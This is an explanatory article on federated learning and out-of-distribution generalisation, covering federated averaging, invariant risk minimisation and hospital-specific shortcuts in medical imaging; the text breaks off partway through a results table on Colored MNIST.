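# Federated clients as environments: learning features that stay predictive across hospitals and other sites

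## What are federated learning and out-of-distribution generalisation?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their holders. For instance, a group of hospitals can jointly train a model to find tumours on scans without sending the scans to each other or to a central archive. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is how well a trained model performs on data from a distribution that was absent from its training, such as scans from a hospital with unfamiliar machines and patients. Researchers studied the two topics largely separately until about 2021. Their overlap is now called federated domain generalisation, and the survey *Federated Domain Generalization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as OOD generalisation with the added constraint that the data remain private and scattered.

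### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The text people type and the photos they take on their phones would make good training data, but much of it is too private or too bulky to upload. In their scheme, the data stay with the *clients*, which are phones in the original proposal and hospitals or banks in others. A *server*, which holds no data, sends the shared model to the clients and combines what they return.

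A model is a function with a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters $w$. A loss function $\ell$ measures the model's error on one example with input $x_i$ and correct label $y_i$. Suppose $K$ clients hold $n$ examples between them, and client $k$ holds $n_k$ of these, the set $\mathcal{P}_k$. The average loss at client $k$, and the overall objective that training should make small, are

$$F_k(w) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{P}_k}\ell(x_i,y_i;w), \qquad f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w).$$

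A hospital with 9,000 of a federation's 10,000 scans therefore carries nine-tenths of the weight.

McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, *federated averaging* (FedAvg), works towards this objective in rounds. Round $t$ goes as follows.

1. The server picks a random fraction $C$ of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client splits its data into batches of $B$ examples. For each batch $b$ it nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\nabla\ell(w;b)$, where the gradient $\nabla\ell$ points towards higher loss and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It goes through its whole dataset $E$ times.
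3. The client sends its new parameters $w^k_{t+1}$ back to the server, without any data.
4. The server averages them, $w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w^k_{t+1}$, and the next round starts from the result.

When only some clients take part, $n$ in the last formula counts just their examples, so the weights add up to one. Keeping data on the clients does not guarantee that it stays private. With a simple word-counting model, for example, the update reveals exactly which words the user typed.

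The local steps reduce communication. If every client took a single step on all its data and then reported, the average of the resulting models would equal one gradient step on $f$, which is what a data centre with all the data would compute. McMahan and colleagues let the clients take many steps between reports and needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds, but the average then no longer exactly equals a gradient step on $f$. A client with 600 examples, $B=50$ and $E=20$ takes 240 steps before it reports, and by then its model has moved some way towards whatever suits its own data. The algebra doesn't guarantee that averaging such models gives a good one.

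McMahan and colleagues tested parameter averaging by training two digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images. The averaged model performed badly when the networks started from different random parameters. When they started from the same parameters, the averaged model had a lower loss on the full training set than either network, which is why every round of FedAvg begins from one common model. Both samples came from the same distribution, so the test doesn't show how well averaging works for hospitals with different patients.

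*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *cross-silo* federated learning, where the clients are institutions such as hospitals, from *cross-device* federated learning, where they are phones or other devices. A cross-silo system typically has 2 to 100 clients, nearly all of them available all the time. A cross-device population may reach ten billion devices. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them per round, with at least 5% expected to drop out, and training may last 500 to 10,000 rounds, so a given phone will probably contribute only once. Random selection of this kind has become the default design, according to *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025).

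The difference between cross-silo and cross-device learning limits which algorithms can run. A server can contact a specific hospital, and the hospital can store values from one round for use in the next, but methods that require the same client to take part repeatedly are of little use with phones. Most prominent production systems are cross-device. Cross-silo learning has had less attention, which prompted the interviews with its practitioners reported in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025).

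### Environments and the ways they differ

An *environment* is a source of data with its own distribution, meaning its own frequencies of inputs and labels. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) gives the example of a model trained on data from ten countries and meant to work in all the others too.

Write $P(x,y)$ for the distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ in one environment. It factors as $P(y\mid x)P(x)$ or as $P(x\mid y)P(y)$, and Avent and colleagues classify the differences between clients by which factor changes. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs $P(x)$ change and $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) imagine a model that learns to outline brain tumours on research-grade 3-tesla MRI scans of mostly older patients and is then used on ordinary 1.5-tesla scans of patients of other ages. The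 images look different, but the correct outline for a given image is the same. Under *label shift*, the label frequencies $P(y)$ change, as between a cancer centre and a district hospital that sees few malignant tumours. The appearance of a label, $P(x\mid y)$, can also change. For example, parked cars are covered in snow in winter only in some parts of the United States.

Finally, *concept shift* is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, where the same input deserves a different label. Two teams of radiologists with different habits would produce it, because, as Castro and colleagues point out, a model trained on hand-drawn outlines learns to copy one team's way of drawing. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) organises more than 82 imaging studies under nearly the same four headings. The type of shift matters in practice because one shared model can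 in principle serve every client under covariate shift, where there is one $P(y\mid x)$ to learn, while each client may need a personalised model, adapted to it alone, under concept shift. Real federations probably have a mix of all these shifts.

The relation between input and label can also hold for one part of the input and fail for another. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because most cows in its training photographs stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. The network then misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach.

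Real systems fail this way. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a study built on images from twenty wildlife cameras, found that recognition software identified cows correctly on alpine pastures but missed or mislabelled them on beaches. The software also did poorly at camera locations that were new to it. The background in such pictures is a *spurious* feature because its link with the label holds in some environments and fails or reverses in others. The animal's shape is an *invariant* feature, with the same relation to the label everywhere. A model that relies on a spurious feature has learned a *shortcut*. At a hospital, the marks that a scanner leaves on its images can be a spurious feature.

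### From average loss to invariance

For a predictor $f$, let the risk $R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e),Y^e)]$ be its expected loss in environment $e$, where $X^e$ and $Y^e$ are the input and label there. Ordinary training uses *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which pools the training data and minimises the average loss, even if the predictor achieves this by relying on shortcuts. FedAvg's objective has the same form, with clients as environments, so FedAvg is the federated version of ERM. OOD generalisation has a more demanding goal. Arjovsky and colleagues aim for a small value of $\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$, the risk in the worst environment, where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ includes unobserved environments.

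They show the conflict between the two aims with three variables. A feature $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and the label $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance. A second feature $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, so it is a by-product of the label, like a note that a doctor adds after the diagnosis. Two training environments differ only in $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing $Y$ on both features gives $X_2$ a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, or about 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second.

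Trained on equal parts of the two environments, ERM gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.94 and $X_1$ a weight of 0.06. Its mean squared error is below 1 in both environments, compared with 10 and 20 for the rule that uses $X_1$ alone. But in a new environment where $X_2$ is fixed at one million, ERM's predictions are near 940,000, while the rule based on $X_1$ works as before. Training against the worst of the observed environments doesn't solve this problem, since Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments.

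The merit of $X_1$ is that its relation to the label does not depend on the environment. To extend this to images, let $\Phi$ be a *representation*, a function that turns a raw input into features. The invariance condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h]=\mathbb{E}[Y^{e'}\mid\Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. In words, the expected label given the representation is equal in all environments. If the label is "diseased or not", then among patients whose scans yield the same features, the same share has the disease at every hospital.

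For the common loss functions the condition holds exactly when one classifier $w$, applied to the features, is optimal in every environment at once. (The letter $w$ stands for this classifier from here on, no longer for all the model's parameters.) The combination $w\circ\Phi$, which first computes the features and then classifies them, is an *invariant predictor*. Invariance alone is not enough, because a representation that discards the whole input can satisfy the condition and predict nothing of interest. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) therefore asks for low loss as well:

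$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, and $\bar w$ ranges over all the classifiers that could replace $w$. The sum is the same as in ERM. The constraint requires that replacing $w$ with another classifier would not lower the risk in any training environment.

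The problem is hard to solve as it stands, because checking each constraint means solving another minimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty of one term per environment, in a version they call IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Now $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself, and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The gradient measures how fast the risk in environment $e$ would change if $w$ moved away from 1. If the gradient is zero, rescaling the predictions would not lower the risk in that environment. The constant $\lambda\ge 0$ sets the weight of the penalty on nonzero gradients.

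In the three-variable example, the gradient for ERM's rule is about $+0.59$ where $\sigma^2=10$ and $-0.59$ where $\sigma^2=20$, so smaller predictions would reduce the loss in the first environment and larger ones would reduce it in the second. The gradients cancel when averaged, so ERM leaves its rule unchanged, but the IRMv1 penalty adds their squares. For the rule based on $X_1$, both gradients are zero. However, its training loss is so much higher that it scores better than ERM's rule on the IRMv1 objective only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 41. Arjovsky and colleagues' proof that invariance across the training environments carries over to all others covers only linear models with enough sufficiently different environments. Each gradient in the penalty depends on one environment's data, so a federated client can compute its own without sharing the data.

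### New data from old clients, and new clients

How well a federated model does on new patients at the hospitals that trained it is a separate question from how well it does at a hospital that took no part. Earlier work mostly ignored the second question or confused it with the first, until Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) gave each a measure in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* They treat clients as random draws from a large population. Let $F_{\text{train}}$ be the average loss on the training data of the participating clients, $F_{\text{val}}$ the expected loss on new data from those same clients, and $F_{\text{unpart}}$ the expected loss over the whole population. The *out-of-sample gap* is $F_{\text{val}}-F_{\text{train}}$, and the *participation gap* is $F_{\text{unpart}}-F_{\text{val}}$. To estimate both gaps, one sets aside some clients entirely (say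 20%) and then some of the data of each remaining client.

Yuan and colleagues did this for six image and text tasks. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the federated model reached 99.8% accuracy on its training data, 57.2% on new data from participating clients and 54.2% on unseen clients. Most of that drop is overfitting. The participation gap of three points was the largest of the six, and the smallest was 0.3. Small gaps can still matter. On handwritten digits, with each writer as a client, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 98.9%, which nearly triples the error rate. The gap also appeared when the researchers trained centrally on pooled data (4.3 points on CIFAR-100), so it comes from differences between clients, not from the averaging.

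The participation gap depends on how researchers construct artificial clients. Many experiments split an ordinary dataset into clients with unequal label frequencies. When Yuan and colleagues split the digits this way, the participation gap nearly vanished, even though the labels were more uneven than in the natural split by writer, where clients differed in handwriting style. An experiment that varies only label frequencies can therefore make generalisation to unseen clients look easy. The number of clients also mattered. With the total amount of data fixed, 80% of the writers contributing 8 images each produced a better model than 5% contributing 128 each, for both participating and unseen writers. Theorists have kept the gaps separate and derive bounds for each, as in *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) and *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error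 of Federated Learning* (2026).

A small participation gap is weaker reassurance than OOD generalisation would be. Yuan and colleagues assume that unseen clients come from the same population as the participants, so training and deployment data become more alike as more clients join. OOD research makes no such assumption and often measures performance in the worst environment, whereas the participation gap is based on average performance. *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization* (Bai, Bagchi and Inouye, 2023) uses a network of hospitals to draw a related distinction between differences in equipment across hospitals during training and changes that may come later, when a hospital replaces its equipment or a new hospital joins. Ten very similar hospitals could train together without difficulty and still produce a model that fails at an eleventh.

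Most work on heterogeneity, the differences between clients' data, treats it as an obstacle to training. Clients with different data pull their local models in different directions during a round, an effect called client drift, and the usual remedies keep each client's update close to the others'. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *FL Games*, object that these remedies are not designed to find the features that stay predictive at a client outside the federation. Finding those features requires differences between clients, because a spurious correlation can be detected only if it changes from one environment to another. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the standard MNIST digits come from many writers, but the dataset's makers shuffled the images together, which destroyed the information about what was stable from writer to writer. A federation never pools its data and so keeps that information.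 Bühlmann adds that the more the environments differ, the better one can identify the variables that cause the label. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Client Is an Environment*, apply the idea to traffic forecasting, where each road sensor is a client with its own weather and rush hours. They use the differences between sensors to separate the shared traffic pattern from local conditions.

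## In what sense is a hospital an environment?

Gupta and colleagues use breast cancer screening to explain how clients correspond to environments. Each client is a hospital with its own collection of mammograms (breast X-rays). Hospitals differ in their machines, their patients and how common the disease is, and these differences can create spurious correlations that exist at only one client. The features that reveal microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer, are the same at every hospital.

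Mathematically, moving to a federation mostly means indexing by client instead of by environment. *Reducing Spurious Correlation for Federated Domain Generalization* (2024) assigns one training environment to each client and replaces averages over environments with averages over clients. Many centralised methods need someone to identify the spurious attribute or define the environments beforehand, and *FedDiverse* (2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that the spurious attribute is known. A federation avoids this step because its data is already divided by client. But that division follows who owns the data, and it may not match the differences that matter for prediction.

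### How scanner marks come to predict disease

A causal graph makes the idea more precise. In such a graph, an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second. A disease alters the tissue and the altered tissue shows up in the scan, while the scanner, the patient's position and the image-processing software leave marks of their own. *FuseFL* (2024) draws such a graph for each client. With $Y$ for the label, $Z$ for the signs of disease (the invariant features), $S$ for the scanner's marks (the spurious features) and $X$ for the scan, it is

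$$Y \to Z \to X \leftarrow S.$$

Nothing in this graph links the marks to the disease, so a model could learn nothing about the patient from the marks alone. A shortcut becomes possible only if some other variable influences both the marks and the disease.

That variable can act inside a single hospital. A patient who is too ill to go to the radiology department gets an X-ray in bed from a portable machine. Severe illness then affects both the diagnosis and the choice of machine, so the portable machine's marks predict disease among that hospital's own patients, which is a *within-client* correlation.

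A *between-client* correlation needs at least two hospitals, because the variable behind it is the hospital itself. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates this with microscope images from two hospitals, one of which produces pinker images and the other more purple ones. Suppose the first hospital mostly screens healthy people and the second mostly treats cancer patients. Within the second hospital, the purple tint doesn't help identify who is ill, since every image has it, but it predicts cancer when the two hospitals' images are combined.

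Suppose hospital $h$ always leaves the same marks $s_h$, and the disease has *prevalence* $\pi_h$ among its patients. Then $P(Y=1\mid S=s_h)=\pi_h$ for every patient there, so the marks $S$ cannot help distinguish patients with the disease from those without it. In the combined data, $S$ varies across hospitals, and the probability of disease varies with it. A hospital that trains alone can therefore learn only within-client correlations. Between-client correlations exist in the combined distribution, which no client holds.

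### Shortcuts within one hospital

Evidence that models use such signals goes back to the late 2010s. Most of it is reported as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays from one New York health system, 3% of which showed a fracture. Models trained on the images identified which scanner model was used with an AUC of 1.00 and fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The researchers then tested fracture prediction on patients with and without fractures who were matched on more and more variables. Matching on age and sex barely changed the AUC (0.76). Adding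 weight, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67, and adding hospital variables such as the scanner, department and order priority lowered it to 0.52. The model had therefore been predicting fractures almost entirely from patient and hospital characteristics associated with them.

This was a weak model, though. It learned from only 572 fracture images, each reduced to ten numbers computed by a network trained on everyday photographs. The researchers repeated the test on a stronger model by Gale and colleagues, who had used about twice as many images and first cropped each one to the hip joint with another network. That model kept its AUC of 0.99 after matching, although there were fewer variables to match on. A model with enough data and a close enough view of the bone may therefore not rely on the shortcut, even when the correlation makes it available.

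Networks also pick up some of these marks more readily than others. *SpurBreast* (2025) trained networks on breast MRI datasets deliberately built so that one attribute at a time correlated with the label. Test accuracy fell sharply when the attribute was the scanner's magnetic field strength or the vertical alignment of the image, but only a little when it was ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery. The problem can also occur without images. *Toward universal representations of the living* gives the hypothetical example of an early-warning system for patient deterioration that does well in its home hospital because it picks up how often the staff there order tests and check on patients.

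A chest drain is a harder case. Doctors insert this tube to treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, so it appears on many X-rays of patients with the condition. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on X-rays in which 75% of patients with pneumothorax and 25% of those without it had a drain. The AUC was 0.995 on test patients who fitted the main pattern (ill with a drain or healthy without one) and 0.23, far worse than guessing, on the rest. Kina and Petersen then recalibrated the scores separately for patients with and without a drain, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups, and the AUC became 0.73 on both sets of test patients. So the network had also learned real signs of pneumothorax, but its final layer had obscured them. The correction requires knowing which patients have a drain.

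Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so the link between drain and diagnosis could hold at every hospital in a federation. The drain would then count as an invariant feature, and comparing clients would not show that it is a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pointed out that models of this kind may generalise well and still have little clinical use. In an emergency department, such a model could miss patients who have not yet been treated, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

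### Shortcuts between hospitals

Zech and colleagues mainly studied the between-client kind. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. Reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. In the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data, Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia and 20% of those without. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient therefore reached an AUC of 0.861.

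A network trained on both collections reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two sources combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on the NIH patients. Networks trained on one source alone did about as well on that source (0.802 and 0.750). The gain on the combined patients came from telling the hospitals apart. Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources, partly from the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right.

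To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between them. With 5% prevalence at both, the network had an AUC of 0.739 on new patients from the same sources and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, so that the hospital itself helped predict the diagnosis, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same sources and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

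Pooling the full collections did not do the same harm. The jointly trained network reached 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on one source. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that extra and more varied data can outweigh the effect of the shortcut.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this trade-off on a much larger scale. They used four public chest X-ray collections, each standing for a hospital: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH's ChestX-ray8 from the United States, and PadChest from Spain. Each collection had between 100,000 and 243,000 images. The nine labels were seven conditions, "any of these" and "no finding". Prevalence varied widely for conditions such as oedema (fluid in the lungs), which had a prevalence of 26% in CheXpert and 1.2% in PadChest.

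For each comparison, they trained one network on images from one hospital and another on those images plus images from a second hospital. They tested both networks on new patients from the two hospitals. Four choices of first hospital, three of second hospital and nine labels give 108 comparisons. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among four groups: patients with and without the condition at each hospital. Average accuracy can be high even when a model misses most of the ill patients at one hospital, but worst-group accuracy is low for such a model.

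Adding data from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. This is surprising because half of the test data came from that same hospital, which should be the best case for adding its data. The combined model also had the advantage of a larger dataset. Cutting the combined dataset to the size of the original raised the share of declines to 51%.

They then checked whether the declines fit the pattern a shortcut would produce. Suppose the condition is more common at hospital A than at hospital B. The rule "ill if from A, healthy if from B" is right for A's ill patients and B's healthy ones, and wrong for the rest. A model that starts to use this rule should improve on the patients the rule classifies correctly and get worse on the others, whereas learning more about the real signs of disease should not harm any group. The shortcut pattern appeared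 in 37 of the 47 declines. In 44 of the 47, the group with the lowest accuracy was one that the rule misclassifies.

The pattern is strong evidence, but the explanation it supports may not account for every decline. Worst-group accuracy depends on the cut-off above which the model predicts disease. Adding a hospital with few ill patients makes a model predict disease less often, so it misses more ill patients even if it cannot tell the hospitals apart. Pneumonia, where many of the declines occurred, had a median worst-group accuracy of only 0.16. Both explanations fit the finding that adding a hospital tended to do more damage when the condition was rarer there. The NIH collection was the most harmful addition, with declines in 59% of its comparisons, and MIMIC-CXR was the least harmful, with 33%. Predictions of an enlarged heart, which is easier to see than pneumonia, almost always benefited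 from a second hospital.

The disease networks' features contained the information about the hospital that the shortcut needs. Compton and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to predict the hospital from the features that each network computed just before its final layer. The classifier was almost perfectly accurate for every network, even when the network had been trained on neither of the hospitals the classifier had to tell apart. The same features gave only 70% to 80% accuracy on the diseases. A separate network, trained to recognise hospitals from only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each image, separated MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from the other two collections with 99.6% accuracy and identified the exact collection 73% of the time.

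To remedy this, the researchers balanced the data by discarding healthy patients from the hospital where the condition was rarer until both hospitals had the same prevalence. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital had reduced it, but the balanced pair beat the single hospital in only 33 of those. Balancing also reduced accuracy in 26 of the 61 comparisons where the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded data. Overall, the balanced pair did worse than the single hospital in about 19% of comparisons, compared with 43% without balancing. When the researchers held dataset size equal, balancing gave lower accuracy than not balancing in only 16% of comparisons.

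Balancing can also fail for a reason unrelated to lost data. It makes hospital and diagnosis independent across the whole dataset, but they can still be related among images that look alike. According to theory cited by Compton and colleagues, this can happen when the image does not fully reveal the hospital. Consistent with this, balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), where the hospital was hardest to predict from the networks' features, though accuracy was still 93%.

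These results all come from pooled training, where a single optimiser processed both hospitals' images and could use the correlation between hospital and disease directly. In federated training no client has both sets of images, so the 43% can't be taken as a failure rate for federations. The result is still relevant to them because FedAvg aims to minimise the same average loss as pooled training.

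The problem also occurs outside X-rays. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used intensive-care records to predict which patients would die. Adding records from other hospitals sometimes lowered overall accuracy and sometimes lowered accuracy for the worst-off subgroup. They attribute this to a trade-off between the benefit of more data and the harm of training on a distribution less like that of the hospital where the model will be used.

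### Hospital marks in newer models

Better networks still detect these marks. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 images from each of the four collections that Compton and colleagues used, gave them a common size and file format, and trained networks to name the collection. The best network scored 99.3 out of 100 (an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms) on images cropped to the lungs, with the upper corners blacked out to hide technicians' markers. It scored 99.0 when everything except the heart and lungs was removed. Thin outlines of the organs alone gave 88.6, where chance is about 25. The outlines contain no scanner texture, so the patients themselves may differ between the collections.

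Many researchers in pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope, now build on *foundation models*, large networks that are trained on huge numbers of unlabelled images and produce features others can reuse. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten such models on 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar features and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Only one model scored above 1, at 1.2, so for the other nine, similarity depended more on the centre than on the cancer type.

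They also linked this to mistakes. Their classifier gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, so a wrong answer can be traced to specific neighbours of the wrong type. If the centre played no role, about one in five of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For the most affected model, more than 95% of the closest wrong-type neighbours did.

The link to mistakes matters because a model's features can contain hospital information that the model does not use. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis (2026)* makes this distinction and describes PathoROB, a test of 20 pathology models on 99,392 patches from 34 centres. Several models organised images more by centre than by biology. When the testers deliberately tied centre to label, the models with more access to technical cues made more errors.

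Model choice and further training both affect robustness. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranks 20 models by robustness on three benchmarks and finds almost the same order on each. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that training such models further to ignore differences in staining and scanners raised PathoROB's robustness index for all of them, by 0.05 to 0.37, with a comparatively small loss in separating biological classes. A hospital that starts from one of these models would inherit whatever traces of staining and scanners remain.

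### Where the correspondence breaks down

A single hospital may contain several environments. Zech and colleagues found that Mount Sinai's inpatient wards used portable Konica Minolta machines, while its emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed. A network told the two departments' images apart without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The researchers noticed the difference in machines only when they looked through the images by hand. A federation that treats Mount Sinai as one client averages over the differences between departments that would expose this shortcut.

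Skin images give indirect evidence that a single hospital can contain several distributions. *FedSPM* (2026) reports experiments on 23,247 photographs of skin lesions from six clinical centres, each treated as a client. Methods that allow for several distributions within a client generally did better than methods that assume only one. The higher accuracy could have other causes, but it is consistent with the Mount Sinai findings. Benchmark designers sometimes deliberately mix several distributions within a client.

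Conversely, several clients can share one environment. Two hospitals in the same chain, with the same scanners and similar patients, contribute two datasets that hardly differ. Experimenters can accidentally create this situation by splitting one hospital's images among several artificial clients. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) avoids it with a rule that keeps all of an institution's data in one client. The number of clients is therefore only a rough guide to the number of environments.

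A different difficulty arises when hospitals differ only in how common a disease is. Many invariance methods assume, as *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) puts it in its formal setup, that the environment causes changes in the features but not directly in the label. A cancer centre breaks this assumption, since its patients are there because they have cancer or might have it. The signs of disease can then fail the invariance condition. Let $h$ be a sign that appears with probability $p(h\mid 1)$ in ill patients and $p(h\mid 0)$ in healthy ones, the same everywhere. By Bayes' rule, the share of patients with the sign who are ill at hospital $e$ is

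$$P_e(Y=1\mid h)=\frac{\pi_e\,p(h\mid 1)}{\pi_e\,p(h\mid 1)+(1-\pi_e)\,p(h\mid 0)},$$

which depends on the prevalence $\pi_e$. Take a shadow that appears in 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of others. With Mount Sinai's prevalence of 34.2%, a patient with the shadow has pneumonia with a probability of 81%. With the NIH's 1.2%, the probability is 9%. The disease looks identical at both hospitals, yet no single classifier based on the shadow is optimal at both, so IRM would treat the shadow as suspect.

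This kind of difference has a simple repair if the hospitals know their prevalences. The formula that Kina and Petersen apply to patients with and without drains also works for hospitals. It converts a probability $r$ from prevalence $\pi_e$ to a common reference prevalence $\pi^*$:

$$r'=\frac{\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_e}\,r}{\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_e}\,r+\frac{1-\pi^*}{1-\pi_e}\,(1-r)}.$$

With $\pi^*=0.5$, both the 81% and the 9% become 89%, and the shadow is invariant again. But a doctor at the low-prevalence hospital needs to know that the chance is 9%, so someone has to convert the figure back. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* raises the broader concern that scanner and hospital variables can correlate with disease severity or lesion visibility, so forcing a model to ignore them may remove legitimate information along with the shortcut.

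Labelling practice causes the most serious problem, and prevalence figures do not help with it. Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate was high partly because the software that extracted labels from radiologists' reports marked an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two sources used a stricter standard, so the same faint shadow could count as pneumonia in New York and as healthy in Indiana. Compton and colleagues suggest differences in labelling as one possible reason why data from a second hospital helped with some diseases and hurt with others. In brain imaging, *A paradigm shift toward explainable and federated intelligence for brain tumor MRI* (Uthra and Sivashankari, 2026) lists annotation practices among the differences that hamper federated learning, along with types of scan that some hospitals lack.

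When hospitals label the same image differently, for example because they disagree on whether to count faint shadows as disease, the clients may have no invariant relation to find. A representation that keeps the shadows cannot satisfy the invariance condition, and one that discards them loses a real sign of disease. Hospital identity also helps predict the recorded label, though it gives no further information about the patient's lungs. Agreeing on a labelling standard before training would remove the conflict. Otherwise, a shared model can only compromise between the standards.

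## Does averaging the clients' models remove spurious correlations?

Averaging usually does not remove spurious correlations. It does remove one that points in opposite directions at different clients, and it weakens one that exists at only a few. A correlation that points the same way at most clients survives, because it also holds in the combined data, and FedAvg works towards the same minimum as training on the combined data.

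### Shape and colour at two clients

Suppose clients A and B hold the same number of pictures. Each picture has one of two equally common labels, and each label has a typical shape and colour. At every client, present or future, the shape matches the label in 75% of pictures, so shape is the invariant feature. The colour matches the label in 90% of pictures at A and 80% at B, but the rate could be very different at other clients, so colour is the spurious feature. Among pictures with the same label, shape and colour vary independently.

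The best prediction from two such clues adds up their log-odds. A clue that is right with probability $p$ adds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ in favour of the label it suggests. Shape gets a weight of $\ln(0.75/0.25)=1.10$. In the combined data colour is right 85% of the time, so its weight is $\ln(0.85/0.15)=1.73$. Because colour has the larger weight, the model always predicts the label that colour suggests, whatever the shape. It scores 85% on the training clients, but only 10% at an unseen client where colour agrees with the label in 10% of pictures. A rule based on shape alone would score 75% at all three clients.

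Gupta and colleagues ran nearly this experiment with neural networks, using Colored MNIST data built with a method from Arjovsky and colleagues. Handwritten digits below 5 get label 0 and the rest get label 1. A random 25% of the labels are then flipped, so even perfect digit recognition predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time. Each image is coloured red or green according to its label after those flips, and the colour is then flipped with a probability of 20% at the first client, 10% at the second and 90% at the test client. The two training clients hold 30,000 images each.

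They trained with FedAvg and with FedSGD, a version in which the clients send an update after every local step. They also built a clothing version of the data and a version from photographs of vehicles and animals, in which the misleading clue is a black patch in the top left or top right corner. The table shows mean accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

| Data | FedSGD, training clients | FedSGD, unseen client | FedAvg, training clients | FedAvg, unseen client |
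|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 84.9 | 10.5 | 84.5 | 12.5 |
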